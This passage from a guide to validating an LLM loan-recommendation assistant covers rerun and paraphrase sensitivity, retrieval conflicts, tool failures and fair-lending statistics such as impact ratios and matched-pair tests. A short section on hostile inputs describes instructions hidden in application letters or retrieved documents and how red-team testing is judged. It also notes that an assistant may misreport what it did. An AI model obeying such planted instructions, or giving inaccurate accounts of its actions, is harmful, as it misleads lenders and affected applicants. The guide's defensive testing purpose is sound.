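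For the loan assistant, software can compare every amount and date in the two versions, and a lending expert can check the other details in a sample. The validator should also rerun the analysis without the doubtful rewrites. When Priest left out every flagged rewrite, pairs of GPT-4o-mini's money decisions disagreed 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% when they were included, so altered facts explained little of the disagreement.

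### Separating wording from rerun variation

Suppose the validator has 400 applications and an approved paraphrase of each. The validator runs the assistant twice on every original and once on every paraphrase. The recommendation changes between the two unchanged runs in 12 cases (3%), and between the first run and the paraphrase in 36 (9%). The difference of about 6 percentage points is therefore due to wording. The margin of error is roughly 3 points, so the wording almost certainly matters, but its effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 points.

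Without the unchanged reruns, the validator would have blamed the wording for all 9 points. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that tests of a patient's gender need a similar baseline. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they altered the patient's gender, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure doesn't by itself show sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, comparing each effect with that of an ordinary paraphrase. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold.

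Their paraphrases changed about as many tokens as the edit under test. That is a sensible rule for the loan assistant too. If adding a sentence about a puppy changes 8% of recommendations, it is fair to compare that figure with the change from another edit of the same size, as well as from an unchanged rerun.

Subtracting the rerun rate can also hide an effect. Suppose the assistant approves a borderline application in half of all runs and refers it in the other half, so two runs of the original disagree 50% of the time. If a paraphrase raises approvals to 90%, a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase still disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). The subtraction therefore gives zero, although the wording made a large difference. Comparing the distributions of decisions over many runs of each wording would reveal it.

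*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) guards against this by running each item twice in each of two wordings, and does not interpret the difference between wordings when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. The study tested 25 models as LLM judges on 880 items, changing only the judge's instructions. After subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself, rewording reduced agreement by 18 points when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5, about 6 when they decided whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 when they picked the better of two texts. The figures for the pairwise choices did not clearly exceed the study's preset 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect. These results are another reason to confine the loan assistant to three words and to keep the wording of any judge's rubric fixed.

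### How much wording still matters

Early results on prompt sensitivity were alarming. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changing only the prompt's formatting moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. Those models are now outdated, and part of the effect came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers in two ways. Under the usual rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. When an LLM judged the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Gemma 2 had been giving correct answers that were not always in the form the rigid scoring expected.

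The same artefact can appear in a loan test if the scoring software accepts only "approve" and counts "I recommend approval" as a change.

Individual answers can vary even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers, and for 73% of questions the verdict was the same across all 12 templates. They take this as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for a benchmark score. But for the other 27%, whether the model got the question right depended on the template, and a declined applicant would care more about that than about the average.

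Priest's main test found the same contrast. With the 36 styles, average differences between groups of writers stayed within half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint led to different money decisions in 3.8% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% with GPT-5-mini. Comparing more versions revealed more affected complaints, with 14.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 22.9% for GPT-5-mini having at least one version that led to a different decision from the rest. These figures include some variation between runs of the same text. A validator who tests one paraphrase per application therefore measures how often two wordings lead to different decisions, and will miss many applications where another wording would have changed the decision.

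Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision did not measurably reduce disagreement. A majority vote over three standard styles lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Spelling and spacing do more damage than paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest loss of accuracy within each family of changes:

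| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Each figure is the worst result in its family from single runs, so it would be above zero even if the changes had no effect. Both models have also been superseded. The low figure for paraphrase may make Opus 4.5 look more robust than it is, because another LLM wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions. An applicant's own rewording would be messier.

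In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in the more recent GPT-5.4. When they replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of words, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping two adjacent letters did less harm. In smaller open models, inserting "um" or "you know" did almost no harm, although it made the prompts longer.

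They attribute this to misspellings breaking familiar words into unusual tokens, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the text. Running a spell-checker first did not reliably restore accuracy. Most failures on mathematics problems involved damaged numbers, which also suggests a simpler cause. A reader can guess what "emploument" means but cannot recover a mistyped debt figure from the sentence around it. The validator should therefore leave digits alone in tests where the output should not change. The rate of typing errors also matters, and the best guide to it is the bank's own collection of letters.

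Layout includes the order of the permitted answers in the prompt. One of Priest's systems, Jev, returns probabilities for the options instead of text. These probabilities changed by an average total variation distance of 0.021 when the same complaint was scored twice, 0.058 when the order of the options was reversed, and 0.091 when the complaint was paraphrased. For the loan assistant, the validator can run the test set with "approve, refer, decline" in each of the six possible orders. If the results differ, the developers' arbitrary choice of order affects who gets a loan.

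### Irrelevant details and other languages

Models seldom treat a plainly irrelevant fact as decisive. In the control tests of *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models named an irrelevant attribute as the decisive one in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, and estimates from their actual choices put the rate at 1.1% to 1.6%. Details that only sound relevant are harder to anticipate. For example, a sick parent mentioned in a loan applicant's letter may or may not bear on repayment, and lending experts should decide whether it does before the test.

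A validator can also search for such details. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, grouped 2,500 synthetic loan applications into ten clusters and showed an LLM three from each. It proposed attributes that might sway a decision and wrote pairs of applications with and without each one. The researchers then tested the candidates on growing samples and dropped the unpromising ones early, which saved about a third of the cost. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, the method turned up effects of English proficiency and formal writing that nobody had put on a list. (It also tested personal attributes such as religion, which need a bias test of their own.)

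For each attribute, the researchers counted only the pairs with different decisions and compared how many changed in each direction. This method is worth copying. For example, adding a detail might change 36 decisions. If 18 approvals become referrals and 18 referrals become approvals, the assistant is unstable. If 34 approvals become referrals and only 2 referrals become approvals, the detail counts against applicants.

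For other languages, a bilingual lending expert has to check the translation, because small ambiguities matter. The Spanish word "renta" can mean income in one country and rent in another. The scoring method can also distort the results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored multiple-choice answers over several wordings of each option instead of one. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish by 1.5 to 2.5 points on science questions, so part of the apparent weakness in Spanish had come from how the options were phrased. Typing errors may also lower scores more in some languages. Zhu and colleagues report that keyboard errors lowered scores on a Chinese mathematics test by 30 points.

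### Reordered and conflicting documents

In a RAG system, the validator can change the retrieved passages as well as the application. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest reordering or rewording them. For the loan assistant, the harder test is to supply conflicting passages, such as the 35% policy and the 40% one. Running the test with each policy first in turn shows whether the assistant uses the newer policy or whichever comes first.

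Past decisions are a less obvious source of conflict. Suppose the bank stores old applications with their outcomes so that the assistant can look up similar cases. The store will contain applicants at 38% whom officers correctly declined under the old limit. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether such records override the written rules. They wrote 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine companies' and agencies' policies, all of them close calls, and placed three very similar past cases beside each request. Then they changed the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" and left everything else alone:

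| Model | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4, not significant |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3, not significant |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4, not significant |

The largest models resist wrong labels, but the cheaper ones that a bank might prefer for routine work do not. A warning in the prompt that past decisions might be wrong reduced DeepSeek's shift from 39 points to 22. The effects would be smaller on ordinary requests, because Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's decisions varied.

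The past cases still affected decisions after their outcomes were removed. All six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve a new request when the similar past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes, for example, seemed to have a minor complaint compared with a guest who had no running water. Labels can also change decisions on individual requests when their average effect is near zero. In a second version of the test, "approve" labels raised Opus 5.5's approval rate on 11 requests and lowered it on 20. A bank that uses past cases should therefore test each one with its recorded outcome, with the opposite outcome and with no outcome.

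### Missing data, long files and requests out of scope

A credit score has a fixed rule for an empty field, but an LLM may fill the gap with a plausible guess unless the prompt gives it a rule. The validator removes one required item at a time, such as the payslip or the list of debts, and checks that the LLM answers "refer" and names the missing item. The LLM must not treat an empty debt section the same as a statement that the applicant has no debts.

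When testing long files, a reviewer should first check what text the LLM received. LLMs can take in only a limited amount of text, and the software may cut a long statement short or pass on only a few passages. If moving a car loan from page 2 to page 38 changes the recommendation, the trace will show whether page 38 reached the LLM. Long conversations can fail in a similar way, because early documents may drop out of the input or the LLM may keep relying on an early, wrong conclusion. Comparing the result after six turns with the result from a new session given the same documents will reveal either problem.

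Zhou expects a system to refuse or redirect requests outside the permitted use. The validator should pair each of these requests with a similar permitted one. For example, a $60,000 application should get no recommendation, but a $20,000 application from someone who has a mortgage should get a normal one. Otherwise the developers could pass the test by making the assistant refuse any request containing the word "mortgage".

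Running these tests together is the LLM equivalent of a stress test. Real files tend to have several problems at once, such as a long, misspelled letter with a missing payslip. Romanou and colleagues applied changes in pairs to a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and some pairs cut its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did. The old economic scenarios are still useful. If the validator cuts every income by 20%, a debt ratio of 34% becomes 42.5%, and the assistant should stop approving that applicant. Stress testing does need some changes for LLMs, because the right result in many of the new scenarios is a safe "refer" rather than a number.

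### Checking the actions as well as the answer

In the worked example, 364 of the 400 paraphrases left the recommendation unchanged, but the assistant may have skipped the credit lookup in some of them. The validator should therefore also compare the traces to check which tools the assistant called, for which applicant and with what figures. The income entered into the debt-to-income calculator should be the same in every run, though the wording of a policy search can reasonably vary.

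The validator can also make a tool fail. If the credit bureau does not respond, the assistant should say so and recommend "refer", because an invented credit record would be far worse than no answer. When a tool can change something, such as a customer's record, the test has to run on a copy of the system. The validator should check the copy afterwards, because the assistant's account of what it did may be wrong.

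### Hostile inputs

Some people will try to make the assistant misbehave, for example by hiding an instruction in an application letter or in a document that the search will find. The validator should ask who carried out the test attacks, how much time and access they had, whether they could adapt after each failure, and what a successful attack would let someone do. Zhou points out that the attacker may be an insider or just a curious user, and that attacks developed on one model often work on others. Passing a fixed set of attacks proves little, because developers can block those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, and an attacker will try others. The rule of three does not help either, because it applies when future cases resemble a random sample of the tested ones, and an attacker picks whichever input works. The bank therefore also needs limits on what the assistant can do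 when an attack succeeds.

### Finding the weak segments

The 6 points due to wording are an average over 400 applications. Suppose 40 of these came from people with irregular income, whom the validator had deliberately oversampled:

| Segment | Applications | Changed on rerun | Changed on paraphrase | Due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 22 (55%) | 47.5 points |
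| Everyone else | 360 | 9 (2.5%) | 14 (3.9%) | 1.4 points |
| All | 400 | 12 (3%) | 36 (9%) | 6 points |

People with irregular income make up a tenth of the sample but account for 22 of the 36 changes. Their recommendation depends heavily on how they describe their earnings, while the effect of wording on everyone else is small enough to be chance. Weighting the segments by their share of the bank's customers makes the problem even harder to see. If people with irregular income are 3% of customers, the overall effect falls to under 3 points.

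Validators of conventional models look for weak segments by sorting errors by field, such as income band or region. This works unchanged for language models with any field that the bank holds. The main change is that validators also need to find segments in the text. They can reuse the clusters that guided the sampling. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also suggest segments based on linguistic features, which for loan letters could be spelling, length or language.

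Searching many segments can produce false alarms. If the true rate of changes is 9% everywhere and the validator divides 400 applications into 20 segments of 20, there is about a 45% chance that at least one segment will show changes in a quarter or more of its applications. The validator should therefore treat a segment's weakness as unconfirmed until a fresh sample from that segment, with new paraphrases and reruns, gives a similar result.

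## Comparing outcomes between groups

Even if the loan assistant gives the same recommendation however an applicant words a letter, it could still recommend approval much less often for one racial group than for another. US lenders have tested conventional models for such gaps for decades. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about this testing. All the interviewees at regulated lenders described a team that does it, but their methods varied widely, partly because regulators had never prescribed a method.

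Federal pressure to run these tests has weakened. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped pursuing claims about unintended disparities. Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* a lawsuit over a similar retreat by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Meanwhile, California legislators have passed a bill to increase state enforcement, as Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

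The simplest tests need only a list of decisions and each applicant's group, so a validator can run them without knowing how the LLM works.

### The impact ratio

The impact ratio is the rate of favourable outcomes in one group divided by the rate in the most favoured group. If the assistant recommends approval for 60 of 200 applicants in group A (30%) and 48 of 200 in group B (24%), the impact ratio for group B is 24/30, or 0.80.

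That result just meets the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline that lenders have adopted. Under this rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. With one fewer approval in group B, the ratio would be 0.78 and the assistant would fail. Because its answers vary between runs, it could pass on one run and fail on the next with the same 400 applications. The validator should therefore run each application several times and average the results, but can otherwise use the impact ratio unchanged.

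The small sample is a bigger problem than the reruns. The usual margin of error for a ratio starts from its logarithm:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √((1 − *p_A*)/(*n_A* *p_A*) + (1 − *p_B*)/(*n_B* *p_B*)) = √(0.70/60 + 0.76/48) = 0.166

Dividing and multiplying 0.80 by exp(1.96 × 0.166), or 1.38, gives a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 1.11. The assistant may be approving group B at little more than half the rate of group A, or at a slightly higher rate than group A. Even if both groups had a true approval rate of 27%, the lower observed rate would be 80% or less of the higher one in about one in six samples of this size.

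To detect a true gap of 30% against 24% in 80% of tests, the validator needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.06²

or about 850 applicants in each group. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a month and a tenth come from group B, collecting them takes more than eight months. Past applications can fill the gap before launch, but extra runs of the same applications mostly cannot. Proving that the assistant passes is nearly as demanding. If the two groups truly have the same 30% approval rate, it takes about 740 applicants in each to have an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.80.

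The ratio also depends on which outcome the validator counts. If the assistant approved 98% of one group and 95% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.97, which is close to parity, but the second group would be refused two and a half times as often. The validator must also choose how to count the loan assistant's "refer" decisions. Suppose that, of the applicants it doesn't approve, the assistant refers 100 in each group and declines 40 in group A and 52 in group B. Counting "refer" as favourable raises the ratio from 0.80 to 0.93. The validator should report approvals, referrals and declines separately, and decide before the test which of them determines a pass.

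### The standardised mean difference

Lenders use the standardised mean difference (SMD) for numerical outputs, such as credit scores. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 660 and 640 and the standard deviation is 80, the SMD is 0.25.

The loan assistant gives no score, so this test has to be adapted. The validator could instead use the share of 20 runs in which the assistant recommends approval, which distinguishes a narrow refusal from a clear one.

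The size of the gap a test can detect depends partly on whether the model rates candidates or ranks them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), three models rated Black and White job candidates, and the average ratings for the two groups differed by between −0.01 and 0.07 standard deviations. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, the margin of error was about 0.05 when it rated candidates and 0.26 when it ranked them.

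A finding of no significant difference means little unless the report also states how large a gap the test could have detected. *AgentFairBench* (2026) found no significant gap in its lending tests, and treats this as evidence against a difference of 0.8 standard deviations but not against one of 0.5. In the loan example, the gap between 30% and 24% is only about 0.14 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the one model used for lending also gave such uniform answers that a gap had little room to appear. A validator should include plenty of borderline applications, because even a biased assistant may decide the obvious ones correctly.

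### Gaps in false approvals and false refusals

The impact ratio ignores whether the decisions were right. With an answer key, the validator can also compare two error rates. The false-refusal rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the assistant does not recommend for approval, and the false-approval rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it does. Here are two very different explanations for the same 48 approvals in group B:

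| | Group A | Group B, first case | Group B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified under the bank's policy | 60 | 46 | 60 |
| Qualified and approved | 54 | 41 | 42 |
| Unqualified and approved | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| False-refusal rate | 10% | 11% | 30% |
| False-approval rate | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first case, the assistant applies the policy about equally well to both groups, but fewer people in group B meet its requirements. In the second, the groups are equally qualified, but the assistant turns away three times as many qualified people from group B. The developers can fix the second problem, but changing the LLM will not help with the first, which comes from the policy.

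Equal error rates do not show that the policy is fair. If the 40% debt limit excludes more of group B without predicting repayment well, an assistant that applies it perfectly will still have no error gap. The experts' labels can also hide bias, for example if the experts doubt irregular income more readily in one group than in the other.

These tests can also be used on an LLM, but the answer key usually has to replace repayment records. They also need larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only some of the applicants. In the second case, the false-refusal rates are based on only 60 people in each group.

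### Why the measures conflict

The share of applicants in a group who are qualified is its base rate. When base rates differ, no imperfect system can make all the usual measures equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains this with an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017. Let *p* be the base rate, *v* the share of approvals that are correct, *m* the false-refusal rate and *f* the false-approval rate. Then

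*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, but only 30 of 100 in group B. In each group, the assistant approves 80% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of its approvals are correct. It makes 40 correct approvals and 10 wrong ones in group A, and 24 correct approvals and 6 wrong ones in group B. The false-approval rate, which is the share of unqualified applicants who are approved, is 10/50, or 20%, in group A and 6/70, or 8.6%, in group B. Making these rates equal would require the groups to differ in the share of qualified applicants approved or the share of approvals that are correct.

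The impact ratio in this example is 30/50, or 0.60, well below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. An assistant that made no errors would have no gap in error rates between the groups, but it would still approve 50 applicants in group A and 30 in group B, giving the same ratio. To reach 0.80 without approving fewer people in group A, it would have to approve at least 10 unqualified people in group B. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) discusses similar trade-offs between accuracy and different measures of fairness.

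The measure must therefore depend on the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, because a false positive there means locking up someone who would not have offended. For loans, *Accept or Deny?* (2025) favours giving qualified applicants the same chance of approval in every group, which means equal false-refusal rates. That is a sensible main measure for the loan assistant, since the bank's loss records don't show wrong refusals. The validator should still check false approvals, because a group that gets more unaffordable loans is also worse off.

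Some lenders avoid the conflict by using past default rates as the standard. Black and colleagues describe a bank that counts a model as low risk if the gap between groups in predicted default rates is no larger than the past gap in actual rates. This test assumes that past differences were acceptable and that past lending did not help cause them. It also requires a predicted default rate, which the loan assistant does not produce.

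### Estimating who belongs to which group

US lenders have to record race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans. They often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For surname *s*, neighbourhood *g* and group *r*, the estimate is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ_k P(*k* | *s*) P(*g* | *k*)

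Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. The probability that an applicant with that surname from that neighbourhood is Black is 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

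In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race to test a version that also uses first names. Giving each voter the most likely label classified 32% of Black voters as White. Of the voters labelled Black, 22% were White.

Mistakes in group labels make gaps look smaller if they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose 22% of the applicants labelled group B actually belong to A, and 11% of those labelled A belong to B. True approval rates of 30% for A and 24% for B then appear as 29.3% and 25.3%, and the ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The number of applicants needed to detect the gap rises from about 850 to about 1,900 in each group.

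Often the mistakes are related to the outcome, and the gap can then widen or narrow. Xin and colleagues compared average car-insurance premiums in the voters' postal areas. With self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mislabelling alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but with estimated race it was $3.42. This is probably because the method is more likely to label people Black in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. The Hispanic gap shrank slightly, from $3.55 to $3.32. Premiums in this study varied only with postal area, age and gender, so address affected both the label and the outcome. The distortion may be smaller for loans.

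*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that better estimates of race do not necessarily give better estimates of the gap between groups. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and Goldin, 2023) offers a correction that cut the error by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. The correction assumes that surnames have no effect on the outcome among people with the same race, address and other recorded facts. That assumption is risky if the loan assistant sees the applicant's name.

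BISG can be applied to LLM decisions without changes, but it has the same faults there. An LLM also reads applicants' letters, which may mention a church, a mosque or a first language. It may treat an applicant differently because of such a clue while BISG puts that applicant in the wrong group. Using another LLM to guess the group from the letter would probably make things worse, because its mistakes would depend on the same text that influenced the decision. A safer check, where the law allows it, is to ask a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily and compare their answers with the estimates.

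### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a model shows a gap between groups, lenders may look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves the same business purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Most of the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates with different designs and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best.

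People often disagree about how much performance a model should give up to reduce a disparity between groups. Some modelling teams reject any loss. One interviewee pointed out that these same teams may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, which makes it hard to argue that a smaller loss is unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. Regulators' wording has also varied. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) cites standards for credit that range from "equally effective" to "approximately equally effective".

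The search for a less discriminatory model also needs a stopping rule. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose stopping when the expected improvement from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. When they retrained models on public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent.

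A bank that rents an LLM cannot retrain it or remove one of its weights, but it can still do a modified version of the search by trying other prompts, models and thresholds.

Switching models can be the cheapest way to reduce gaps between groups. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Their AUCs were almost the same, from 0.74 to 0.77, but the impact ratio for the worst-off racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. GPT-4o and o3-mini both had an AUC of 0.76, but their impact ratios were 0.77 and 0.64. These models are now old, and the lowest ratio among seven groups will tend to be low partly by chance. DeepSeek R1, the best LLM on race, fell to 0.62 when the researchers grouped candidates by both race and gender. The researchers work for Eightfold, a vendor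 whose own hiring model scored better than the LLMs on accuracy and race.

**Examples in the prompt.** Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared conventional models with GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 credit records. They gave the LLM 16 examples, balanced by sex and by whether the customer had defaulted:

| Method | Accuracy | Average recall for defaulters and non-defaulters | Gap between the sexes in favourable predictions |
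|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no correction | 81.3% | 62.8% | 2.1 points |
| Conventional models, average of eight corrections | 81.0% | 63.7% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 77.9% | 55.7% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced examples | 71.1% | 63.4% | 2.5 |

The balanced examples cut the LLM's gap by 6.2 points and its accuracy by 6.8 points. But its average recall, the share of each class that it identified correctly, went up. Without examples, it had apparently predicted "no default" for nearly everyone, which gives good accuracy when most people repay. Whether the fairer results came with worse performance therefore depends on the measure used. The same method also widened the gap between age groups from 1.8 to 6.7 points. For this job, a conventional model was a better alternative than a new prompt, because it was fairer and more accurate from the start.

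Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies of such prompts looked more promising because their test sets had equal numbers from each group and each outcome, which removes the differences in base rates. On income data, the gap in favourable predictions was on average 138% larger with the natural mix of people than with a balanced test set. A validator who oversamples small groups should therefore weight the results to match the bank's real applicants.

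Instructions to be fair are easy to add to a prompt but unreliable. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had denied. Each model received two versions of every application, one set in a mainly minority neighbourhood (or one with many Asian residents) and one in a mainly White neighbourhood. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced the difference in denial rates from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the difference to 14.1. Telling Qwen2.5 7B to be unbiased and obey the law raised its difference from 4.1 to 6.8. The prompts did not use the format these models had learned in training, which may have changed how they responded to the instructions.

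*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) reports that prompting a small Llama model for fairness helped in some cases but substantially reduced accuracy. Generating 32 chains of reasoning for each case, and giving more weight to those that a second model scored as fairer, reduced the gaps without a significant loss of accuracy, but this requires 32 times as many answers. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) instead trained a small classifier on the probabilities that a closed LLM gives to each answer. Their method also asks the LLM to guess each person's group, which many US lenders would avoid because they read the law as barring the use of information about race in building a model. A bank could more easily adjust a single threshold that applies to everyone, such as the token probability below which a recommendation goes to an officer.

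When a developer tries many prompts, the best result is likely to be partly luck. If a developer tested 20 prompts, each with a true ratio of 0.80, on separate samples of 200 applicants per group, the best would typically show a ratio of about 1.09. The best prompt therefore needs to be retested on a fresh sample. The stopping rule from Hays and colleagues does not correct for this luck when a developer rewrites prompts after each result, because the rule assumes that one fixed procedure generates all the candidates.

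Many lenders deliberately keep developers from seeing applicants' race, but repeated testing can also leak information about it to them. For this reason, one lender in the interviews limits how often its modellers can run an automatic bias check. Such a limit matters more for an LLM because a developer can try 150 prompts in an afternoon.

### When someone else decides, or nobody does

The ratio of 0.80 describes the loan assistant's recommendations, but an officer makes the decision. If officers accept every "approve" and also approve 20% of the remaining applicants in each group, group A ends up with 88 approvals and group B with 78, a ratio of 0.89. If they approve only 10% of the remaining applicants in group B but still 20% in group A, the ratio is 0.72. The validator should calculate the ratio both before and after the officer's decision, and compare how often officers overrule the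 assistant in each group. Doing this before launch requires a trial with real officers. Agarwal and colleagues had no human reviewer in their study, and they say it is untested whether one would catch or amplify the disparities they found.

Counting decisions also misses differences in how a model explains them. Mistral 7B denied the two versions of the mortgage applications at nearly the same rate. But when it denied both versions of an application from a mainly Hispanic area of New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the version set in a White area.

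If the assistant only summarises applications, the validator can still compare officers' decisions between groups, but a gap could come from the summary, the officer or the policy. The validator can have officers decide some cases with the summary and similar cases without it, and see whether the gap changes. The validator can also count how often summaries include specific facts from the file, such as a missed payment. Counting facts will not show whether a summary has a colder tone or more doubtful wording.

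A chatbot that answers customers' general questions may have no favourable outcome to count. The validator can still count refusals and transfers to a person, and apply the impact ratio to them. The ratio does not work for the answers themselves, so the validator has to compare what the system writes when only the customer's group changes.

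## Changing one personal attribute, and bias in free text

A gap in approval rates between two groups can come from the loan assistant, the lending policy or real differences between the applicants. To rule out the last two, the validator runs a matched-pair test, which gives the assistant two inputs that differ only in one personal attribute and compares the answers. If the assistant recommends approval for Emily Walsh but not for Lakisha Jones, whose application is otherwise identical, the cause is either the name or chance.

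The method comes from field studies of discrimination. Fair-housing groups in the US sent pairs of testers, one Black and one White, to ask about the same home while giving the same income and job. Researchers have tested employers similarly with invented résumés, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts two of the best-known studies. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names, based on about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

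A validator can submit one file to an LLM thousands of times with a single detail changed, because a new session has no record of the earlier version. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) planned almost 1.5 million requests for *Before a Human Reads the Name*.

### Building the pairs

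The validator first decides how the file will reveal the applicant's group. Names suit the loan assistant because every application has one. A pronoun or title can show gender, although "Mrs." also shows that the applicant is married. An explicit statement of the group is the clearest signal, but few real loan files contain one. Dialect matters only if the system reads text that applicants wrote themselves.

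The model also has to detect the signal. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a name, pronouns, memberships and sometimes a language, then asked four models which group the candidate belonged to. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a test finds no gap for Native American applicants, the model may have missed the signal.

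A test that uses only one name per group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names for each group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés. The names should also suggest a similar social class and region. When an address signals the group, the neighbourhoods need matching too. Agarwal and colleagues paired each minority neighbourhood with a mainly White one in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10%.

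The validator should run each version through the normal software in its own session, in random order, so that a vendor update halfway through affects both groups equally. If the system compares applicants side by side, the validator also has to rotate their positions. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the candidate listed first gained 0.09 standard deviations in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

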